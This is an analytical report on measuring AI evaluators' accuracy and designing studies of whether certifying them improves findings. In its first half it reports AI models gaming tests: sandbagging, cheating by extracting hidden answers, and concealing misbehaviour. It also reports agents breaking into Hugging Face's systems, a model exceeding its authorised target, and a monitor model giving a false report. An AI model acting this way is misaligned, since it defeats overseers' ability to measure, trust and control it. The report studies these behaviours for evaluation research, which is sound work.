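*AuditBench* is a much larger set of tests, with 56 models made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives purely positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but behaves normally with everyone else. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. A second AI model marked the attempt successful if any guess was right.

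The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Each figure is based on 896 attempts, so chance variation between attempts has little effect. The figures depend much more on which behaviours were chosen. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. A set with more behaviours like the first would have given the same agent a higher average.

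### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. This gap is serious because the agent gets ten guesses per attempt and isn't penalised for wrong ones, so even a successful attempt can include nine wrong guesses.

Suppose that five of every 100 models have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that an evaluator detects 58% of them, or about three. If the evaluator also flags 10% of the 95 clean models, only 23% of its warnings will be correct, compared with 75% if it flags 1% of them. A developer therefore learns little from the detection rate alone about whether to believe a warning.

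Two experiments did include clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform in tests. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three clean ones, and tried to make them hard to tell apart. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining all five, then another 80 with permission to train the models further.

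After the first phase, the second team had classified only one model correctly, a sandbagger. It had flagged all three benign models and judged the other sandbagger fit for deployment. After the second phase, it had classified two correctly. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one benign model, but it was no longer confident enough to flag the sandbagger it had first caught.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result, also with five models. The team trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign ones. A researcher, helped by an automated auditing program, classified all five correctly within two hours.

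| Experiment | Evaluator | Planted behaviour detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | No clean models |
| Bricken and colleagues | One AI agent; many combined | In 13% of attempts; 42% | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat only; with best tool | In 35.5% of attempts; 58.0% | No clean models |
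| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Human team | In 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team | In 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Researcher with auditing program | In 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |

Tossing a coin for each of five models would get all five right about 3% of the time, and at most one right about 19% of the time. The researcher in the sabotage experiment therefore probably did better than guessing. The team in the sandbagging experiment showed no sign of doing better than guessing, though it may have done no worse. Neither experiment measures a rate precisely. Even with no false alarms on two clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 84%.

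The contrast is most likely due to how hard the models were to detect. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide, and some of the saboteurs stated their aim outright in their written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues' models came from people trying to mislead the evaluators. An evaluator's detection rate depends on which models are tested, much as a laboratory's score depends on which samples the organiser sends.

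It also describes a particular combination of person and tool. In the sabotage experiment, the auditing program's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The program had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost in averages over about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, so someone using the same program who read only the summary would have missed both.

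### Several evaluators, one model

A capability score usually can't be checked by planting something for the evaluator to find. The nearest thing to proficiency testing is to have several evaluators test the same model and compare their results.

Government institutes began doing this in 2024. According to UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, their international network now has members from Australia to the United States. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the model Llama-3.1 405B. They used a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a reading test in which some questions have no answer (SQuAD2.0):

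| Institute | Mathematics: correct answers | Reading: F1 score | Method for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

(The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.)

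Singapore and the United States had given the model the same eight worked examples, but their mathematics results at first differed by more than five points. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, which means that well over half of the apparent errors had come from the test rather than from the model's mathematics.

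Here the comparison worked as proficiency testing should, by exposing a fault that the evaluator could find and correct. On the reading test, however, the American institute had spent more time on its instructions and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British one, but neither had made a mistake. They had measured how the model performs with different amounts of help, so averaging the three scores would not give a result closer to a true value.

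The gap between the American and British reading scores is more than 20 times the stated margin of either score, which suggests that the margins cover chance variation within one method but not the effect of choosing a different method. A reader who saw only 73.3 ± 0.4 would be far too confident in that score.

Later exercises focused more on how to test than on differences between institutes. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In the third, the institutes tested AI agents. Three members of the network ran the cybersecurity tests in that exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

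The other half of the third exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, is less useful for comparing evaluators, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two AI models judged whether each agent had acted safely, and people from the participating institutes then judged the same records. The "discrepancy rate" is the share of tasks on which the person and the AI judge disagreed.

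The discrepancy rate can understate an AI judge's error rate because the people checking the verdicts could see them before deciding. If an AI judge is wrong about 10% of tasks and people accept half of its mistakes, the discrepancy rate will be 5%. For an independent check, people would have to judge the tasks before seeing the AI judges' verdicts.

The definition of a pass also affects the results. Seah and colleagues counted it as a failure when an agent refused a harmless request and, in some tasks, when it could not operate its tools. Another evaluator could reasonably call both outcomes safe and report a higher pass rate for the same behaviour. UK AISI reported that the two agents' best pass rates in any language in this exercise were about 57% and 35%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation. The institute thought the lower rates might point to greater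 safety problems with agents, but warned that the models, topics and amount of data had all changed.

### One model, several scores

The results of a single evaluator can vary even more than those of the three institutes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's results on puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which created the games, ran the model with two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

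| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Depending on the settings, the same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. In ARC Prize's view, one harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Both are worth measuring, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. The Next Web had previously made the same comparison.

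OpenAI has an interest in the harness that gives higher scores. It had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar features tripled Sol's score. But OpenAI's marking can't explain the effect, because ARC Prize found a large effect with Astra in its own tests.

Laboratories can call a low reading for the liver enzyme ALT biased because they have agreed on a reference method. AI evaluators have no such method for measuring a model's ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. They can compare results within one harness, as laboratories do within a peer group, but that comparison can't show which harness better reflects how people will use the model.

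The marking rule alone can have an even larger effect. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting a hidden answer instead of solving the task. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
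|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

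An evaluator that published only the 11.3-hour figure would have misled its readers even though it followed its rules. Two evaluators using METR's usual rule might also disagree about which attempts were cheating. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated evaluators' results can also vary with the background information they receive.

### Waiting for events

A risk judgement is partly a forecast, so later events can in principle show whether it was right. In June 2026, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. If Sol were soon running research projects with no human help, METR would clearly have been wrong.

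If that never happens, METR will deserve only modest credit, because a correct forecast is good evidence of skill only if a simpler method would have got it wrong. METR based its judgement mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on its own uncertain time horizons. Anyone who expected the trend to continue could have made the same forecast.

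When harms are rare, a poor evaluator can also go undetected for a long time. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 1% chance of a serious incident for each model it approves, but the real chance is 10%. If it approved one model a month, the chance of seeing no incident in 28 months would still be above 5%.

The events that become known are a selective sample. If an evaluator calls a model dangerous and the developer withholds it or adds safeguards, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. An evaluator who called every model dangerous would therefore seldom be proved wrong. Approved models are tested more fully through use, but someone still has to notice and disclose any incident, and the developer often holds the records.

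METR's account of its work on Sol shows how much an evaluator depends on the developer. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, and METR found this openness reassuring. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

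METR also warned that a fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that future models had learned to evade monitoring. The same doubt applies to the Brazilian laboratories' counts of their own incorrect reports, since a lower count could mean that the laboratories detected fewer of their errors.

In July 2026, soon after METR's report, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had already noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, so the break-in fits its general picture of OpenAI's models. But the break-in neither confirms nor refutes the judgement about automated research, which concerned a different danger.

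The incident led OpenAI to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. Both the test and the figures are the developer's own. A model with no violations in 100 trials could still have a true violation rate of nearly 4%, and it might go beyond its target more often on other tasks.

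### Wrong answer keys

Independent answers can be wrong. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, found faults in the tests used to check solutions.

Faulty answer keys lower scores and can make a very high score suspicious. Suppose the keys for 10% of the problems reject every correct solution. A model that solves every problem will then score 90%. A model could score 95% only by giving some wrong answers that match the faulty keys, perhaps because it had seen them in training. Comparing evaluators who all used the same key would not reveal the fault, just as comparing laboratories does not reveal a bias they share.

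Researchers who plant the answer in a known-answer model know only what they added, so this method is less safe than it seems. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the oddities their original model already had, so an evaluator who correctly reports one of them gets no credit.

The "benign" models in the sabotage experiment had a similar problem. One of them, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. The researcher treated this as a warning sign but did not conclude that the model was a saboteur. If he had flagged it, this would have counted as a false alarm under the answer key, even though he had found real misbehaviour.

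### Planted and natural behaviours

Even a correct answer key is useful only if planted behaviours resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training. This resemblance is the AI version of commutability. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because the narrow training that creates them changes a small and recognisable part of the model. For sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that deception trained into a model on purpose may be harder to detect than deception that arises by accident.

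*AuditBench* shows how much the way a behaviour is planted in a model can affect the agent's success rate. The easiest and hardest groups of models had the same 14 behaviours. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession.

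The ranking of the tools also changed. The tool with the best overall score worked especially well on models that had learned from documents, but on the hardest group the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points. If tools rank differently on two kinds of planted behaviour, their ranking may change again on natural behaviour. An evaluator that chooses tools by their scores on known-answer models could therefore end up with the wrong ones for its real work.

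There is a little evidence that success at finding planted behaviours carries over to unplanned ones. Another of Bricken and colleagues' agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, and also found unplanned ones in Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. Nobody knows how many unplanned behaviours it missed, so its detection rate for them is unknown.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make even a well-chosen test a poor guide to ordinary use. More realistic tests might reduce that risk. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had an auditing program build tests from real instructions, tools and code. The average score on their measure of realism, or how hard the tests were to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models exploited flaws in their tasks about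 as often as before, whereas the blood-lead laboratories did worse on disguised samples. The audit result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and the tests were still often distinguishable from real work.

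## What study would show that certifying AI evaluators improves their findings?

Several governments now certify AI evaluators, or plan to. Here, "certify" means to accredit, license or register the people or firms who test AI systems. None of the schemes described below requires evaluators to find a known fault before they are certified.

### What the schemes require

Singapore has gone furthest in accrediting AI testers. Its technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), introduced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on 14 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation, the IMDA subsidiary that runs the scheme, set out the criteria before the launch in *AI Tester Accreditation*. Assessors compare the tests a firm offers with official guidelines and review its track record, finances and capacity.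 Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the main guideline covers five risks of applications built on language models, the tests to run for each and how to interpret the results. A firm can therefore show that it runs suitable tests without showing that it finds the faults in an application.

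California passed two laws in September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" on or after 1 January 2029 to register with the state first. A covered audit checks the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so it is closer to a laboratory inspection than to proficiency testing. Auditors must file their business details, any accreditations they hold and their operating procedure.

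The only provision of AB 1405 that comes close to addressing accuracy requires an auditor's operating procedure to give the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The auditor may redact trade secrets, and it doesn't have to explain anything if it makes no such claims.

The other law lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, and no company has to hire a designated organisation. Applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Once designated, they report each year on their methods and funding, but not on how often they are wrong. But the law sets only the minimum the agency must consider, so the agency could add a known-answer test without new legislation.

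Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check that they comply with the state's safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. Levi and colleagues mention no licence or test for demonstrating this competence, so in practice the developer may be the first to judge whether its auditor is good enough.

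The UK government has decided to wait before accrediting firms that test AI. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it judged the market too immature for accreditation to bring its full benefits, partly because there are few standards to accredit firms against. It planned to start with a code of ethics and a list of skills, and to consider certifying or registering individuals later. Meanwhile UKAS, the national accreditation service, has accredited its first body to certify companies' AI management systems. Those certificates cover how a company organises its work on AI and don't show whether an evaluator's findings are correct.

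### A claim that a study could test

"Certification improves findings" is too vague to test. A more precise version would be: *firms that have applied for certification will miss fewer planted problems in the 12 months after they receive it than similar applicants who are still waiting, and will not raise more false alarms.*

**The evaluators** would be all the firms that apply for certification, including those that fail or give up. If the study counted only the certified firms, average findings could improve just because weak firms had dropped out.

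The study has to test a particular certification scheme. Singapore's assessors examine a firm's tests, whereas California's register mainly collects documents, so a good result for one would be little evidence that the other works.

**The outcome** needs three measures:

- missed problems, or the share of planted behaviours that the evaluator does not report
- false alarms, or the share of clean models that it wrongly flags
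- size of error, for numerical findings such as a capability score, measured against a reference result and a test method agreed in advance

Researchers need to measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate because an evaluator can miss fewer problems just by flagging more models. If five in 100 models have a hidden behaviour, and detection rises from 60% to 75% while false alarms rise from 10% to 25%, the share of warnings that are correct would fall from 24% to 14%.

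Firms still waiting for certification take the same tests at the same time, as a comparison group. The comparison runs for 12 months because a Singapore certificate lasts that long. Some of the tests should come late in the year, in case firms prepare carefully for the assessment and then relax.

The test models should also be disguised as ordinary client work. Laboratories made about four times as many unacceptable errors on blood-lead samples when they didn't know the samples were tests, and an AI evaluator has just as much reason to take extra care when it knows its certificate depends on the result. A company could hire a testing firm to examine a customer-service chatbot with a fault planted by researchers. It would be much harder to disguise the test from an evaluator that works with only two or three large developers and knows their staff. Whether or not the test is disguised, the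 people who grade the reports should not know which firms are certified.

### Four designs

Studies of AI evaluators have to rule out the same three rival explanations as laboratory studies. The designs below run from weakest to strongest:

| Design | Better evaluators choose certification | Poor evaluators drop out | Everyone improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified against uncertified | Not excluded | Excluded only if researchers also test the firms that leave | Excluded, if both groups take the tests in the same months |
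| Before and after, same evaluators | Mostly excluded | Excluded if researchers follow every firm | Not excluded |
| Staggered introduction | Excluded, if firms do not choose their own dates | Excluded if researchers follow every firm | Mostly excluded |
| Random assignment | Excluded | Excluded if researchers count every firm in its original group | Excluded |

Simply comparing certified and uncertified evaluators is the easiest study to do and the least informative. EY and PwC are among the firms that have shown interest in Singapore's scheme, and they have more money and staff than a five-person start-up. If they find more faults, the reason may be their size rather than certification, just as hospital size accounted for about half of the gap between accredited and unaccredited American laboratories.

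A before-and-after study compares each firm with itself, so differences in size between firms matter less. But AI testing tools improve quickly. If an evaluator detects 60% of planted problems in 2027, before certification, and 75% in 2028, after it, a new auditing tool may account for more of the improvement than certification does.

In a staggered introduction, some evaluators are certified earlier than others, and those still waiting show how much evaluators are improving anyway. AB 1405 doesn't allow this within California because its ban on unregistered auditors starts on the same day for all of them. SB 813 might, because designation is voluntary. If more auditors apply than the agency can assess at once, it will have to assess some before others.

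If the agency sets that order by lottery, the staggered introduction also becomes a randomised trial. Every firm that qualifies still gets a certificate eventually. The trial would work only if firms could keep selling their services while they waited, as they can under a voluntary scheme.

All four designs need information that researchers can't recover later, as the federal rules for doctors' laboratories showed. To compare certified with uncertified firms, researchers must know how accurate each was at the start. A before-and-after study needs at least one round of known-answer tests before any firm starts preparing for its assessment, and firms may start months before they apply. A staggered introduction needs several such rounds, to show whether accuracy was already changing differently in the early and late groups. A randomised trial doesn't need a starting score, though one makes it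 more precise. It does need a full list of willing firms before the draw, and a fixed rule for scoring a firm that later withdraws.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best model for such a trial comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, a state in western India, many factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

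Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new auditing system for two years. These factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year part of each auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The other factories kept the old system.

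Engineers repeated measurements at factories in both groups, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with a second reading from the same chimney, as in a split-specimen study.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore reported at most about one violator in eight. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

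The experiment tested incentives, not certification. Auditors in both groups already needed the regulator's approval to do this work, but false reporting was still widespread. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill can't have been the main problem. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

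Of the American laws, AB 1405 allows reasonable payment from the audited company, and SB 813 forbids only payment that depends on the result. Neither law stops a company from choosing a more lenient auditor the following year. Gujarat's factories could do the same, which gave their auditors an incentive to be lenient. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version restricts job-seeking only while the audit is under way.

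The effect on AI evaluators could well be smaller. A chimney reading is a routine measurement, so a false one usually means the auditor measured improperly or misreported the result. An AI evaluator may work honestly and still miss a hidden behaviour because nobody has a reliable way to find it. Better incentives would not solve that problem, but a certificate that required real skill might help more than it would have in Gujarat.

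### How many evaluators a trial needs

Suppose that uncertified evaluators detect 60% of planted problems, about the rate of the best-equipped AI agent in *AuditBench*, and that researchers want to know whether certification raises this to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, the number of audits per group is:

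n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With 0.60 and 0.75, this gives 7.85 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225, or about 149 audits in each group.

That figure would be right if 149 different evaluators each examined one model, but in practice each evaluator would examine several, so the audits would not be independent. Ten audits by one skilled team reveal less about certification than ten audits by ten teams, because the one team's skill affects all ten of its results.

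Statisticians describe this overlap with the **intraclass correlation**, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between evaluators. A value of 0.2 means that evaluators' true detection rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so a rate of 40% or 80% would not be unusual. The number of audits has to grow by the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (audits per evaluator − 1) × intraclass correlation

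With ten audits per evaluator and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group then needs about 418 audits by 42 evaluators, so the whole trial needs 84 evaluators.

Nobody has measured the correlation for AI evaluators, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Audits per evaluator | Evaluators per group if the correlation is 0.05 | Evaluators per group if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
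| 5 | 36 | 54 |
| 10 | 22 | 42 |
| 20 | 15 | 36 |
| 40 | 11 | 33 |

If evaluators differ a lot, extra audits soon stop helping. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial would still need 30 evaluators per group even with unlimited audits. A small pilot to measure the correlation would therefore be worth running first.

Detecting a change in false alarms may require an even larger trial. Researchers would need about 55 evaluators per group to detect a fall in the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10%, assuming ten clean models per evaluator and the same correlation.

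### How many evaluators exist

The Straits Times named seven testing firms that had shown early interest in Singapore's scheme. Even if all seven joined a trial, it would have only a twelfth of the evaluators it needed.

Recruiting 84 evaluators for a trial could be difficult even in Britain. The UK government counts 524 companies in its AI assurance market, but it also cites an earlier estimate of 161 British assurance firms, and the trial would need over half of those 161. Many would be unsuitable, because "assurance" includes risk assessments and governance advice as well as technical testing, and the government says that independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market.

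The field is even smaller for the most advanced models, because examining them takes scarce skills and a great deal of computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access free. At that price, model access for 836 audits would cost more than $330 million.

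A planted-behaviour audit should take far less work than an inquiry into what hundreds of agents did. In the sandbagging experiment, the evaluators first spent 160 person-hours on five models, or 32 per model. At that rate, 836 audits would take about 27,000 hours, or 15 people working full-time for a year. That is expensive but feasible, and the shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle than the expense.

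### What a small field can still test

A trial with few evaluators can reliably detect only a very large effect. For example, about eight evaluators per group would be enough if certification raised the detection rate from 60% to 90%. If a trial of that size found no difference, certification might still produce a smaller but useful improvement. Many of the laboratory studies that reported no benefit from accreditation were also too small to rule out a useful one.

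Giving each evaluator known-answer tests before and after certification makes better use of a small group, because lasting differences in skill between evaluators largely cancel out. With a correlation of 0.2 and the same rise from 60% to 75%, researchers would need about 119 audits before certification and 119 after. Seven firms could do this with 17 audits each before and 17 each after.

Researchers would have to make sure the later models were not easier. They could prepare two sets of models and give half the firms set A first and the other half set B first. No evaluator should see the same model twice, and the answers would have to stay secret until the end. Singapore's 12-month certificates would suit this design, since firms could evaluate one set when they apply and the other when they renew.

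This plan has no comparison group, so better tools could explain the whole improvement. Assigning certification places by lottery would solve the problem but require a larger study, because researchers would be comparing the changes in two groups, each with its own chance variation. They would need about 26 evaluators, half of them waiting for certification, each doing 20 audits before the first group is certified and 20 after. That is over 1,000 audits, more than the simpler trial needs, but with less than a third of the evaluators. The lottery study would need more evaluators if their skills drifted in different directions for reasons other than certification.

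Researchers could also test parts of a scheme instead of the certificate. A firm is either certified or not, but many of the requirements can vary from one audit to the next. For example, researchers could randomly choose which audits get a second reviewer, or which are paid for from a central fund. Each evaluator would work under both arrangements, so differences between evaluators would again cancel out, and 12 evaluators with ten audits of each kind would be enough. Gujarat's experiment had the same advantage because it assigned factories rather than auditors. Testing a second reviewer this way could show that one catches more problems, but it could not show what a complete certification scheme would do.

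Several countries could also pool their evaluators. The government institutes that already run joint tests could agree on one set of known-answer models and send them to firms in Singapore, Britain and California. Firms under different rules would then at least have comparable scores. Singapore's testing programme alone would provide limited data. It had examined 30 AI applications from its launch in February 2025 to May 2026 (Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*).

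### Certify now or wait for evidence?

Much of the case for certifying evaluators now doesn't depend on whether certification makes them more accurate. For example, AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess systems they helped build, or to staff an audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Few people would want a trial before accepting such independence rules, even though their effect on findings is unknown.

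A company may also give an evaluator more access if certification binds the evaluator to confidentiality. The UK government reports that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because companies fear for their commercial secrets. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, cites a suggestion that government involvement in approving auditors could reduce the security risks of giving them access. If certification leads to better access, evaluators might find more problems without becoming more skilled.

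The third argument is that accreditation could ensure minimum competence. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, said in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published in the newsletter fathomai, that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". Fathom, which publishes the newsletter, sponsored SB 813, and Brown's firm could gain from accreditation, so neither is neutral. But the problem he describes is plausible. Vulcan's co-founder told The Straits Times that many testers may simply run publicly available questions against a client's system. An assessor could identify such firms by reading their procedures, without any known-answer test.

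Cost is the most obvious objection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law limits registration fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover the full estimate and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it could keep out a small group of specialists. Singapore charges no fee, which avoids this problem.

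If certification reduces the number of evaluators, they could find fewer problems in total, even if those who remain are better. Suppose that 100 AI systems each have a serious fault and all of them are audited. Evaluators who detect 60% of faults will find 60. If certification raises the rate to 75% but leaves only enough evaluators to audit 70 of the systems, they will find about 53. They would have to audit at least 80 systems to find as many faults as before. NTIA warns that strict or concentrated credentials could restrict the supply of evaluators.

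Certification could also give false assurance. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register of auditors without such standards would promote questionable audits and breed distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for audits, but the UK government, which wants the auditing industry to grow, had a similar worry. It thought that certifying an evaluator's methods could imply a consensus on good practice that does not yet exist.

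California's agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, and AI Verify Foundation says that accreditation does not guarantee a safe system. These warnings may have little effect, because the foundation also tells firms that accreditation will boost their credibility, and California auditors must put their state registration number on every advertisement. A buyer who sees the number could easily assume that someone has checked the auditor's work.

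The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of certificate. The arguments about independence and confidentiality support rules of conduct, which can start now. The objection about false assurance applies mainly to certificates that buyers may take as an endorsement of an evaluator's findings. Regulators could reduce that risk by listing each evaluator on the register with its results on tests with known answers, including false alarms. If an evaluator had never taken such a test, buyers would learn more from a note saying so than from a registration number.

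From 2029, every evaluator in California will have to register, and it will then be too late to measure how accurate they were beforehand. A first round of known-answer tests before then would not commit the state to anything, and it would also be useful to people who think the register is a mistake.
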